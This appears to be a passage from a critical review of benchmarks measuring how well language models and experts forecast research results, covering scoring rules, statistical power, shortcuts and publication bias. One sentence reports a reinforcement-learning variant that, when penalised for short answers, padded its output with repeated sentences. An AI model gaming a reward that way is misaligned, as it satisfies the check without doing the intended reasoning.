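The experts may have scored so low in chemistry because some of them lacked the relevant expertise. *SciPredict* says that each expert's specialism closely matched the questions, but the specialisms listed for analytical chemistry include "digital technologies applied to education", and those for particle physics include zoology. The newest models in the test date from late 2025, so today's models may well score higher.

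Models scored about three points higher when they were also given background facts chosen by an expert. Asking a model to write its own background usually lowered its score. Most models also did better when the expert's list repeated facts they had already gotten right, so missing knowledge doesn't fully explain the gain. Models seem to be poor at identifying which facts matter for a given experiment, which experienced researchers do well.

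### Knowing which results are predictable

The experts and models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts got about 5% right when they gave the lowest rating and about 80% when they gave the highest. Models got about 20% right whatever rating they gave, and their accuracy didn't vary with their stated confidence either.

For planning research, this matters more than the average score, because the experts know which experiments they could skip. There can't be many such experiments, since with 82 correct answers in total, the experts can have given the top rating to about 100 questions at most. The models also did better on the questions that humans rated as predictable. A laboratory could therefore use human ratings to decide when to trust the model, even if the model's own output can't be used for this.

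In one published answer, an expert predicted a ratio of particle-count statistics in collisions of gold nuclei. An earlier run of the same detector had found about 0.4, so the expert gave that as the answer and rated the question very feasible. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. The expert's explanation cites numbered figures in two earlier papers, which suggests that the expert looked them up, whereas the models had no access to web search. Part of the experts' advantage may therefore come from finding similar results and knowing that they had found them.

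On BrainBench, models were right more often when they were more confident, which seems to contradict this finding. However, the two tests measure confidence differently. BrainBench uses the gap between two perplexities, which the team calculates from the model's internal probabilities, while *SciPredict* uses a number that the model generates when prompted. The probabilities may contain information about the model's reliability that the generated number lacks. Companies often don't give users access to those probabilities, so a laboratory using a commercial model may have only the generated number.

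### How much of the difference comes from the format

The two headline scores have different chance baselines. Random guessing gets 50% on BrainBench. In *SciPredict*, someone who guesses on the multiple-choice questions and gets everything else wrong would score between 10% and 13%, if each multiple-choice question has one correct option. The last column of the table shows each score's improvement over chance as a share of the maximum possible improvement.

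| Test and forecaster | Score | Guessing | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench, average model | 81.4% | 50% | 63% |
| BrainBench, experts | 63.4% | 50% | 27% |
| *SciPredict*, best model | 25.3% | 10–13% | 14–17% |
| *SciPredict*, experts | 20.3% | 10–13% | 8–11% |

This correction reduces the gap between the tests from 43 percentage points to fewer than 20 for the experts, but only from 56 points to a little under 50 for the models. Weaker models can't explain the models' remaining gap, because those in *SciPredict* are two or three years newer.

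Much of the rest probably comes from having to produce an answer instead of recognising one. *SciPredict* tested this by removing the options from its multiple-choice questions and asking for an answer in words. Accuracy fell for nearly every model family, although the experiments were the same. Questions that required a number were the hardest.

An open answer also has to be right about several things at once. For one neuroscience question, a model must predict what happens to fear in mice when researchers switch dopamine signals on or off in two parts of the amygdala. The checklist has seven points, covering both parts, both manipulations and two stages of the experiment. Suppose a model gets each point right 81% of the time, like the average model on BrainBench, its errors are independent, and the marker requires all seven points. It would answer the question correctly 23% of the time.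 Most questions have shorter checklists or none, so this is an extreme case, but it shows that the same knowledge can produce an accuracy of 81% or 23%, depending on the test.

The format may not be the only explanation. Only 19 of the 405 questions are in neuroscience, and other fields may be harder to predict. The questions also often concern a detail of a paper, such as the drift of a modulator, while BrainBench alters the main finding, which the literature covers more fully. Separating these effects would require testing the same models on the same experiments in both formats.

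Researchers rarely need an answer as exact as a drift in decibels to choose an experiment. A researcher with ten ideas mostly wants to know which will work, and predicting the direction of an effect is often enough. In that respect, the two-way choice in BrainBench is closer to her problem than a numerical question is. But BrainBench compares two possible results of one experiment, while she has to compare different experiments that no one has run.

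## Forecasting which of two machine learning ideas works better

A researcher with several untested ideas has to compare different experiments. Wen and colleagues' benchmark tests this kind of comparison using paired summaries of research ideas. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, identified the better method in 77% of 1,585 test pairs. On 45 pairs in natural language processing, it scored 64.4%, compared with 48.9% for human experts.

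The 77% figure has a margin of error of about two points, but 45 pairs are too few to establish that the system is better than experts. It is also hard to tell how much the system is judging the ideas and how much it is recognising other features that published winners share.

### From papers to pairs

The pairs of ideas come from conference papers. A paper that proposes a new way to jailbreak language models, for example, usually compares it with other ways on several benchmarks, and each comparison provides two ideas and a winner. The winner is the idea that does better on most of the benchmarks, so a narrow win on three benchmarks out of five counts the same as a large win on all five.

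The extraction made mistakes, so annotators checked the test pairs and rewrote or removed the faulty ones. The most common mistake was reading a metric backwards, such as treating high perplexity as good. The annotators also removed pairs in which one method had an unfair set-up and served only as an upper or lower bound, since the better method would have been easy to predict.

Only one idea in a test pair has to be newer than GPT-4.1's training cut-off, so a pair can compare a new method with an old baseline that appears many times in the model's training data. Even if the result of the comparison isn't in that data, GPT-4.1 may be able to identify which method is older.

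The reported size of the test set varies. The preprint and the abstract on the NeurIPS conference page give 1,585 pairs, the conference paper gives 1,444, and a later study that used the test set gives 1,750. The margin of error on 77% is about two percentage points for all three sizes.

### Training on past results

The system uses a retrieval agent to find earlier papers relevant to the two ideas. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 then reads the ideas with the agent's findings and predicts which idea works better. The fine-tuning made most of the difference. GPT-4.1 with retrieval but no fine-tuning scored 51.4%, according to *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, the later study that reused the test set. Wen and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, did no better than random guessing with the same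 retrieval.

Written reasoning didn't help either, and forecasts got worse when the model used reasoning it had generated itself. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* found much the same with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. The researchers trained one copy on the answers alone, and it scored 77.1% on their own test. Another copy, trained on explanations taken from papers followed by the answers, scored 37.5%.

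The team then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers without prescribing its reasoning, and the resulting models scored about 70%. One variant learned to skip the reasoning. When the team penalised short answers, this model repeated the same three or four sentences before naming a winner. It scored 72.7%, slightly more than the variants that produced coherent arguments.

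One likely cause is that authors write their explanations after they have seen the result. A model can easily produce a sensible argument for either of two methods, and one that argues for a method before answering may predict less accurately than one that answers immediately. The drawback of immediate answers is that a laboratory gets a ranking without reasons. Wen and colleagues concede that their system is a black box and offers a human collaborator little beyond a list of priorities.

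### What counts as guessing

The claim that o3 did no better than random guessing depends on the scoring rule. Because inconsistent answers count as wrong, a forecaster that flips a coin for each answer scores 25%. One that always picks the summary with more commas, regardless of order, can be just as ignorant and score 50%. In general, a forecaster with no knowledge scores *c*/2, where *c* is the share of pairs on which its two answers agree.

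So a score near 50% is at chance level only if the model almost always agrees with itself. The comparison is easier to read after converting the score into the accuracy the model would have if it answered each pair once, in random order. Exactly one of two inconsistent answers is right, which gives

accuracy if asked once = score + (1 − *c*)/2

This conversion raises GPT-4.1's 51.4% to 57% if the model was consistent on 89% of pairs, and to 72% if it was consistent on 59%. Both consistency rates are realistic, since GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had them on the 869 test pairs of *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. The table shows the converted results for that test.

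| Forecaster | Score, both orders | Consistent pairs | Correct when consistent | Accuracy if asked once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 29% | 69% | 56% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 59% | 68% | 61% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 61.1% | 89% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 77.1% | 94% | 82% | 80% |

Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B appears to do worse than chance, but when it gave the same answer with the ideas in either order, it was right as often as GPT-5. The few pairs on which a small model is consistent are probably the easy ones, so this doesn't make it as good as GPT-5. Fine-tuning raised its score by 57 points but its accuracy when asked once by only 24, so more than half of the gain came from learning to ignore the order of the ideas.

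The same may be true of part of GPT-4.1's rise from 51.4% to 77%. The rule is reasonable for a tool that people want to rely on, since a prediction that changes when the ideas swap places is a nuisance. But it doesn't support the claim that untrained models have no ability to tell which ideas work.

### Forty-five pairs and twenty-five experts

In the comparison with people, five of the 25 experts judged each of the 45 pairs, an average of nine pairs per expert. Their majority vote counted as the human answer. It was right on 22 pairs, and the system was right on 29.

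The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) overlap a good deal, running from 35% to 63% for the experts and from 50% to 77% for the system. The experts and the system judged the same pairs, so the strength of the evidence also depends on how often they got the same pairs wrong. If their mistakes were unrelated, a gap of at least seven pairs would arise by chance about one time in five. The gap would be significant at the 5% level only if the experts got at most one pair right that the system got wrong.

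The scoring rule disadvantages the system if the experts saw each pair in only one order. Counting an inconsistent answer as half right would leave the system's lead unchanged or increase it. The lead is smaller against the best expert on each topic, who scored 60.0%, or 27 pairs, two fewer than the system.

That 60.0% isn't good evidence of skill among the experts. If five people guess at random on nine pairs, the best of them will get 69% on average. The experts' majority vote, which was right 48.9% of the time, also gives little evidence of skill. Voting amplifies even modest skill when people make independent errors, so five experts who are each right 60% of the time would produce a majority that is right 68% of the time. Even if the majority's true accuracy were 63%, the top of its interval, each expert would be right only about 57% of the time.

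So the experts may have been almost unable to judge in nine minutes which of these ideas worked better, or shared preferences may have misled them. Wen and colleagues suspect the second explanation and suggest that people are drawn to recent or mathematically elaborate ideas that turn out not to work. Either way, the test can't show where the system ranks among human researchers, because a percentile within a group that scores at chance means very little.

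The 45 pairs also seem to have been harder than usual for the system, which would have got about 35 right at its 77% accuracy on the full test set. A fairer comparison would use a few hundred pairs and give people the time and tools they have when they plan their own experiments.

### Ideas that nobody had published

Wen and colleagues call unpublished ideas the real test. The 35 unpublished ideas they used were all new ways to prompt language models, half generated by a language model and half written by human experts. Other researchers then carried out each idea, which took an average of 103.4 hours, and wrote up the results. The ideas probably come from the project behind *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, which recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas.

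Each pair compared a new idea with its baseline. After dropping ties, the team had 33 pairs, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). The 95% interval runs from 47% to 78%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing and, barely, the 77% accuracy on published ideas.

How often the baseline won also matters. If it won 21 of the 33 comparisons, someone who always bet against the new idea would have matched the system. That strategy is plausible because attempts to improve a prompt often fail.

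More data of this kind would settle the question, but collecting enough would take more than 10,000 hours of expert work. A team would need about 100 ideas, at 103 hours each, to have an 80% chance of showing that a forecaster with 64% accuracy does better than random guessing.

### Looking for shortcuts

A forecaster could do well on published pairs without understanding the methods if the winning summaries tend to be longer or to describe newer techniques. Wen and colleagues tested their system for several such shortcuts, including recency, length and the names of famous laboratories. To test for reliance on names, they added one such as Google DeepMind to the summary of the losing idea. A system that relied on names would have switched its prediction to that idea. They report that their system passed these tests.

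They also used a language model to look for shortcuts that people might not think of. In each of 500 rounds, the model read five pairs of ideas, sorted into those the system preferred and those it rejected, and proposed a difference between the two groups, for instance that the preferred ideas rely more on advanced mathematics. For each of the 500 hypotheses, a language model then split the whole test set into pairs in which the winner fitted the description and pairs in which it didn't. If the system was using that feature as a shortcut, its accuracy should drop sharply on the pairs in which the winner didn't fit.

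Across 289 hypotheses about features the system might favour, its accuracy averaged 81.3% when the feature pointed to the winner and 68.5% when it didn't. The team flagged the 34 cases in which the second figure was below 62%. Some of these showed that the system often preferred ideas that were more complex or more closely tailored to one task. For advanced mathematics, the figures were 79.7% and 73.8%, a difference the team considered harmless.

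One weakness of this procedure is that the team discarded every hypothesis that fitted the winner in more than 75% or fewer than 25% of pairs. A feature that identifies the winner in 80% of pairs would therefore have been excluded, even though it would be a better shortcut than any on the final list.

The tests also examine one feature at a time, while a fine-tuned model can combine many. Suppose a system with no knowledge of machine learning took a majority vote among 25 independent superficial features, each of which correctly predicted the winner in 57.5% of pairs. It would be right 78% of the time overall, 71% of the time when any given feature was wrong, and 83% of the time when that feature was right. These figures are close to the real system's 77%, 68.5% and 81.3%, and the hypothetical system would pass every test in the series.

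This doesn't mean the system works that way. A good judge of ideas would produce similar figures, because some of the features do go with better methods. The tests rule out dependence on any single feature they covered, but they can't distinguish good judgment from reliance on many weak hints. Wen and colleagues accept that they can't rule out reliance on spurious features.

### Eleven thousand pairs from leaderboards

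*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* takes its pairs of ideas from PapersWithCode, a website that ranked published methods by their scores on each benchmark. The researchers, at TCS Research and IISER Pune in India, had a language model summarise the idea behind each entry and leave out names, dates and results. They then paired ideas from the same leaderboard and year group whose scores were about one, two or three standard deviations apart. They used 10,619 of the 11,488 pairs for training and the other 869 for testing.

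Each pair of ideas is compared on a single benchmark, so the same method can win one comparison and lose another. In the team's example, an audio classifier did better than its competitor on one sound dataset and worse on a second, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted both results correctly.

The model was also more accurate when the performance gap between two ideas was larger, scoring 71% on the closest pairs and about 85% on the rest. GPT-5 scored 62% on the closest pairs and 56% on the pairs with the largest gap, though there were only 91 of the latter. This is odd for a forecaster that understands the methods, because large differences should be easier to predict than small ones.

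The 77.1% matches the score of Wen and colleagues' system to the nearest point, but the two tests differ in an important way. The PapersWithCode test splits the data by idea, so no test idea appears in training, but the ideas in the two sets come from the same years and mostly the same leaderboards. When the fine-tuned model judges a test pair from 2021, it has already learned from other pairs which kinds of method did well that year. A researcher who wants to know what will work next year has no results from that year to learn from.

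The team also tested the models on ideas from 2024 or later in fields outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties. On these 705 pairs, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's, and the best of the other trained variants reached 49.1%. If asked once, the fine-tuned model would be right roughly 56% of the time, GPT-5 54% and the best variant 59%. On the test set borrowed from Wen and colleagues, the best variant scored 67.5%. The team compares this with the 51.4% that GPT-4.1 scored before fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 scored almost ten points higher than the variant.

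Dates explain part of the performance on the main test. The newer idea won in 482 of the 869 pairs and the older one in 185. In the other 202, both ideas came from the same year. Someone who always chose the newer idea, and guessed when the years were the same, would be right about 67% of the time. The summaries give no dates, but a reader who knows the field can estimate a method's date to within a few years from the kind of network it uses. For some of its choices, one of the variants trained by reinforcement learning output a justification that called an idea "more recent".

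The fine-tuned model scored 85% when the newer idea won, 70% when the older one did, and 65% when both ideas were from the same year. The team argues that this difference isn't a fault, because newer methods do tend to beat older ones. That is right for predicting a leaderboard. But a researcher choosing between ten ideas thought of all of them recently, so knowing that new ideas tend to beat old ones doesn't help her. The relevant figure for her is the 65%. It is still clearly better than guessing, which would give at most 50% under the scoring rule.

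The team also used the fine-tuned model to rank all the ideas on a leaderboard. It put the best idea first on 45% of leaderboards, compared with 35% for GPT-5. In the other fields, GPT-5 did better, with 43% compared with 32% for the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning improved the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.17, but it widened the average gap between the model's confidence and its actual accuracy from 9 to 14 points.

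### What authors choose to publish

A paper rarely proposes a method that loses to its own baseline. When a pair consists of a paper's proposal and one of its baselines, a forecaster can therefore usually pick the winner by identifying the proposal. Summaries can reveal which is the proposal even with the results removed, because authors tend to describe their own method at greater length and fit it more closely to the task. Wen and colleagues flagged specialisation, among other features. The amount of technical detail mattered less, since their system got 70.6% right even when the winner's summary was less detailed.

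Leaderboards reduce this problem because most entries were the main proposal of some paper, but they have other problems. Authors usually tune their own method more than the baselines, so the recorded winner may be the idea that got more tuning. On leaderboards for general question answering or programming, scores also depend heavily on the size and training data of the underlying language model, and the new idea may account for little of the difference between entries.

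Unpublished failures are harder to correct for. Suppose combinations of two existing methods are easy to propose but seldom work, and only the successful ones are published. A model trained on papers would learn to predict that combinations work. A laboratory's own list of candidates also includes the combinations that would fail, so the model would be too optimistic about the kind of idea that people and language models produce most easily.

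*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes a test of whether publication bias causes such errors. In medicine, researchers can use trial registries to compare the share of studies that succeeded with the share of published results that are positive. If language models make larger errors in subfields where the two shares differ more, publication bias is probably a cause. The test is still only a proposal, and the size of the effect in machine learning is unknown.

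Another approach is to use comparisons that don't come from published papers. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (2026) asks models to choose the better of two solutions to a machine learning task, across 18,438 pairs. Without fine-tuning for the task, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking was right on 61.5% of pairs and GPT-5.1 on 58.8%, compared with 50% for guessing. Always picking the more complex solution got 50.8%, so complexity was not a useful hint in this set, although the system trained on published papers often favoured it. The models' lead over guessing is modest, but it is harder to attribute to authors' habits.

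In published papers the modified version nearly always wins, but experiments run specifically to test forecasting can have the opposite bias. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 compare pairs of training runs that differed in a single change, after showing them the first fifth of each run. GPT-5.6 Sol improved on a simple extrapolation only for changes to the training code. The modified run lost in those pairs, so a rule that always picks the unmodified run solved them too. The team repeated the experiment with both helpful and harmful changes, which a test of judgment needs. Claude Opus 5 did better on changes to the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls. It ordered 73% to 77% of those pairs correctly whether or not it had read a description of the change, so it may have relied on the early part of the training curves.

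In the same experiment, Zhao and colleagues also had the models forecast the final loss of each run separately, then checked whether the forecasts put the two runs in the right order. Without the learning-rate pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.72 when it compared the runs directly and 0.54 when the order came from its separate forecasts. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.94 and 0.62, on only 39 pairs. A model can therefore be better at choosing between two experiments than its separate forecasts suggest.

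## Forecasting the size of a machine learning result

Predicting which of two ideas is better doesn't show how much better it is. An idea that cuts a model's loss by 0.001 and one that cuts it by 0.05 both beat an unchanged baseline, but the second reduction is fifty times as large. A researcher with limited compute needs to know the size of the difference, especially if the better idea takes ten times as much compute to test. She can also skip an experiment if its predicted gain is too small to detect above the noise of a single run.

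Numerical forecasts also predict which idea in each pair will do better. Forecasts for ten ideas cover all 45 pairs, and the resulting comparisons are always consistent, whereas separate pairwise choices can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

A forecaster can predict a score without judging the idea being tested. *MLE-World* (2026), which trains a model to predict what happens when machine learning code runs, reports that statistics about the task are enough to predict many of the scores. Someone who knows that most solutions to a task score about 0.85 can answer 0.85 every time and usually be close. A test of judgment therefore has to use forecasts of how much an idea changes the score, or at least compare forecasts of the score with a rule that ignores the idea.

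### 288 ideas on eight tasks

To measure the change, Bansal and colleagues took eight past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine learning engineering, including dog breed identification, New York taxi fares and toxic comment detection. For each one they started from a working solution that would rank near the middle of the leaderboard. A language model proposed four changes to this solution, then two further changes to each of the four modified solutions, giving 12 ideas. The same model implemented every idea and ran it once, for at most 15 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each did this for all eight competitions, producing 288 ideas in total. The team dropped 19 because a run failed or a forecaster gave no usable answer, leaving 269.

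To get results in both directions, the team asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse. These had to be changes that a competent researcher might propose in good faith. Fable 5.1's ideas for improving the score worked 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%. Between 15% and 27% of the ideas meant to worsen the score improved it.

The tasks use different metrics, such as an error in dollars for taxi fares and a score between 0 and 1 for toxic comments. To pool the tasks, the team divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task, and flipped the sign where lower is better. A change of +1σ is an improvement as large as the typical spread of changes on the task.

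Five models then forecast the results without task-specific training. Each received the competition's description, the current code and its score, the idea, and the exact code change, and predicted the new score. The last column of the table can be calculated from the first two.

| Forecaster | R² | Slope | Right direction | Average result when the forecast is +1σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | +0.80σ |
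| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | +0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | +0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | +0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | +0.62σ |

Under the bell-curve assumption, a researcher who ran Opus 5.5's top-ranked idea from a long list would get about 70% of the best idea's gain, compared with 36% for Kimi K3's top-ranked idea.

The figures for direction are less impressive than they look, because someone who knew only whether the proposer was trying to help or to harm would name the right direction for up to 74% of the ideas. The forecasters didn't have this information, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did worse than this rule and Opus 5.5 beat it by only eight points. Many ideas changed the score by less than 0.25σ, and the direction of such small changes may depend on how the data happened to be split. Every model did better once the team left these ideas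 out.

The harmful ideas probably also raise R² by widening the range of results, whereas every idea on a laboratory's own list is supposed to help. If a fifth of the variation in results lies between the two groups of ideas, and Opus 5.5 predicts all of that part, its R² within each group would be about 0.36 and its top pick would get 60% of the available gain.

### Do the models underestimate large changes?

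For each model, Bansal and colleagues fitted a line that gives the typical forecast for each actual result. Every line has a slope below 1, so they conclude that every model underestimates how much an idea will change the score. For an actual change of +2σ, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about +1.2σ and Kimi K3 about +0.5σ.

A researcher knows the forecast and wants to estimate the result, so she needs the line that predicts results from forecasts. For Opus 5.5, the slope of that line is R² divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. When Opus 5.5 predicts a gain of 1σ, the average result is only 0.8σ, so she should reduce its forecasts by a fifth. She should reduce Kimi K3's by almost 40%.

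Both descriptions are correct because an imperfect forecaster misses some of the causes of a large result, so it underestimates the largest changes, but it also makes errors that push some forecasts too far. If a forecaster's predictions were right on average at every forecast size, its slope would equal its R². All five slopes are higher than the corresponding R², so a prompt that urged the models to predict bigger changes would make their forecasts worse.

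### A few large results

Opus 5.5 reached an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's R² ranged from 0.81 on a tabular data task to 0.02 on identifying leaves. The two image tasks, dog breeds and cleaning up scanned documents, were the hardest for the best model.

A handful of results can decide these figures, because each task has only about 34 ideas and R² weights each result by the square of its distance from the average. In one competition, the task is to predict which requests for a free pizza will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column that shows whether the data name the person who gave the pizza, since a named giver strongly suggests that the request succeeded. The score rose by 2.75σ. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96σ and Kimi K3 a fall of 0.54σ. If the average change on this task was near zero, that one idea accounts for about a fifth of the variation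 in the task's results.

Opus 5.5 also made large mistakes. GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in the penalty that keeps the dog breed classifier's weights small, and predicted that this would lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a fall, of 1.29σ, but the score rose by 1.00σ.

Each idea ran only once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained half is noise. The team did have Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each implement the same 66 ideas on three tasks. The two versions scored within 0.25σ of each other for 58 ideas, and their scores were identical for 25 of those. So it matters little which model writes the code. But the identical scores suggest that both versions used the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so the comparison doesn't show how much a different seed would change the scores.

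The study also has no human baseline. An experienced Kaggle competitor's predictions for these ideas might have an R² of 0.3 or 0.7, and without that figure we can't use the test to rank an AI against humans, as a takeoff model requires.

### Reasoning, code and past results

More reasoning helped the three strongest models. From the lowest to the highest reasoning setting, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. It hardly changed for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. By contrast, Wen and colleagues' fine-tuned model did worse when it reasoned first. This may be because the newer models had code and a current score to reason about, whereas reasoning from a short summary of a method mostly produces a plausible story.

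The three strongest models also did worse without the code change. A description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Most of these differences were within the margin of error.

A model that favoured its own ideas would be a poor judge in a system that both proposes and selects ideas. Bansal and colleagues tested for this bias by comparing each model's forecasts for its own ideas with other models' forecasts for the same ideas, after correcting for each model's general optimism. The average difference was 0.01σ, with a 95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ.

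Records of past experiments seem to matter far more than reasoning for these forecasts. Researchers at Amazon and several universities collected 2,653 experiments for *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. The experiments came from nine set-ups, most of which train language models. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each new change. Across five set-ups, the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual gains averaged 0.51 without past results and 0.77 when the model could read earlier results from the same set-up.

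One of these set-ups is a language model with 100 million parameters. On it, raising the forecasting model's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while providing past results at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89. The team also compared 13 forecasting models on this set-up. Their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without past results and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so every model did better with past results than any did without them. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that showing a model related training runs cut its error on loss curves by 39%.

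Records of past results help in predicting the size of a change as well as the ranking. In a set-up that trains a small model on competition mathematics, Claude Opus 5's predictions of gains were off by an average of 1.58 percentage points without records and 0.91 with records of 180 past results. Ridge regression, a simple statistical method, was off by 1.11 points using the same records, so it was more accurate than Claude Opus 5 relying only on general knowledge of machine learning.

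Records from other set-ups help less. Across five set-ups that train language models from scratch, they raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. They can also mislead a method that only looks up similar cases. One such method predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for updating a model's weights, would improve a model's score by 0.018 bits per byte, because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But this model's standard recipe already used Muon, and the variant made the score 0.036 worse. Claude Opus 5, without any records, had predicted it would be 0.035 worse.

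These results make it harder to define a fair comparison with people. A researcher who has spent a year on one training set-up remembers its past results, so her score would reflect that experience as much as her general judgment. A model without records of those results is closer to a researcher who has just joined the project.

### The forecasting test inside TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn's TasteVal mainly measures taste by the compute it saves, but it includes a smaller forecasting test with 1,173 experiments from 120 research attempts on four tasks. Language models proposed some of the experiments and human experts proposed others. The forecaster reads the task, the description of one experiment, and the earlier experiments from the same attempt with their scores. It then predicts the new experiment's validation score, which is the score on data set aside for checking progress. The tasks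 are new and unpublished, so a model can't have read which solutions do well on them.

A forecast that misses by 0.03 is good in an attempt where scores jump around and poor in one where they barely move. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore divide the error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt:

scaled error = |predicted score − actual score| / average change between earlier scores

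Suppose that the first three experiments ended with losses of 3.40, 3.20 and 3.30. The loss changed by 0.20 and then by 0.10, an average of 0.15. A model predicts 3.11 for the fourth experiment, and the result is 3.14. Dividing the error of 0.03 by the average change gives a scaled error of 0.2. Predicting the most recent loss, 3.30, would have given an error of 0.16, or 1.07 after scaling. Predicting the lowest loss so far, 3.20, would have given an error of 0.06, or 0.4 after scaling.

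The scaled error is capped at 2. Without this cap, if the fourth experiment had failed with a loss of 5, the model's scaled error would have been 12.6, and a few such failures would have dominated the average. The cap also helps when earlier scores were almost identical, because dividing by a tiny change makes even a small error look large.

Over the whole test, repeating the last score gives an average scaled error of 0.608, and repeating the best score so far gives 0.561. A forecaster has to beat these figures to show that it learned anything from the experiment's description.

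To estimate the noise floor, Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds and scored every result. A forecaster that knew each experiment's true average would still have a scaled error of 0.211. If the noise follows a bell curve, the standard deviation across repeated runs of an experiment is roughly a quarter of the usual change from one experiment to the next. The real floor is higher because the reruns didn't include the variation that comes from two programmers implementing the same description slightly differently.

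Since GPT-4 Turbo, the error has fallen by about 0.05 a year. Models now have an error of about 0.41, halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor. Measured from the better of the two simple rules, they have closed about 43% of the gap. Jaffe and Sherburn fitted an S-shaped curve to the trend. On that curve, models close 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a 95% interval from October 2029 to December 2031.

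That is slow compared with TasteVal's main measure, the compute multiplier, which has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The forecasting questions may not test some of the skills that improved. Jaffe and Sherburn removed experiments that refer to earlier ones, to keep each description self-contained, but a good researcher's next step is often a variation on the last. They also did not have people make the same forecasts, although human experts had proposed some of the experiments.

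### Predicting benchmark scores from a description

In an earlier study, *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) had models read a description of a benchmark, with its name removed, and predict GPT-4's or GPT-4o's score on it. The models had no code or past scores to work from. The dataset, first called PRECOG and later EvalCast, contains 2,290 results from published papers, converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

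GPT-5's predictions were off by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 points for results from 2025. Always predicting the average score would have given average errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points. The correlation between GPT-5's predictions and the actual scores was 0.69 (R² = 0.48) for the older results and 0.62 (R² = 0.38) for the newer ones.

One example uses a benchmark of word puzzles from a radio programme. Callers solve some live within seconds, while listeners have a week for the others. From descriptions of the two kinds of puzzle, the forecaster predicted that GPT-4o would solve 68% of the live puzzles and 14% of the weekly ones. GPT-4o actually solved 65% and 6%.

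Park and colleagues took several precautions against contamination. An audit found that GPT-5 could identify about 70% of the source papers when it used its built-in web search, so they replaced the search with one that excluded those papers. They also collected 79 results from newly released papers and had the models predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. GPT-5's average error on these results was 15.0 points, about the same as before.

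Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions, spending two to three minutes on each and looking nothing up. Their predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for always predicting the average. GPT-5 did better on the same questions, but seven students working quickly are a weak expert baseline. Park and colleagues call the result exploratory.

The test measures whether a model can tell how hard a benchmark is, which is useful to benchmark designers. It is a much weaker measure of the ability to choose research ideas. Benchmark scores vary so widely that a forecaster can get a high correlation by separating easy tests from hard ones, and an average error of almost 15 points would hide nearly any improvement from a new method.

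A model can still rank results well when its estimates of their size are far off. Park and colleagues also compared pairs of parts from the same benchmark under identical conditions. GPT-5's average error was only four or five points smaller than that of Qwen3-32B, an open model, but GPT-5 put the pairs in the right order nearly 20 percentage points more often.

### From the models of 2025 to those of late 2026

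In Wen and colleagues' study, models without fine-tuning seemed to do no better than guessing. By October 2026, Opus 5.5 without fine-tuning could explain half the variation in Bansal and colleagues' results. Under the bell-curve assumption, its R² corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 75%, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra and 62% for Kimi K3.

Part of the difference comes from the tests. Wen and colleagues used a scoring rule that penalised inconsistent answers, which can hide a modest ability. Their models compared short summaries of methods that had all been judged worth publishing. Opus 5.5 read the full code and the code's current score, and its questions included many changes that another model had designed to fail. GPT-5's correlations on benchmark scores also show that untuned models in 2025 could forecast some results well above chance.

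*Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* is a closer comparison because it also uses solutions to machine learning tasks. Untuned models were right on about 60% of its pairs. Kimi K3's converted score of 62% is not meaningfully better, but the strongest models of late 2026 appear to be at least ten points ahead. The comparison is inexact because the paper's pairs consisted of whole solutions, while the newer figures come from single changes, half of them meant to make results worse.

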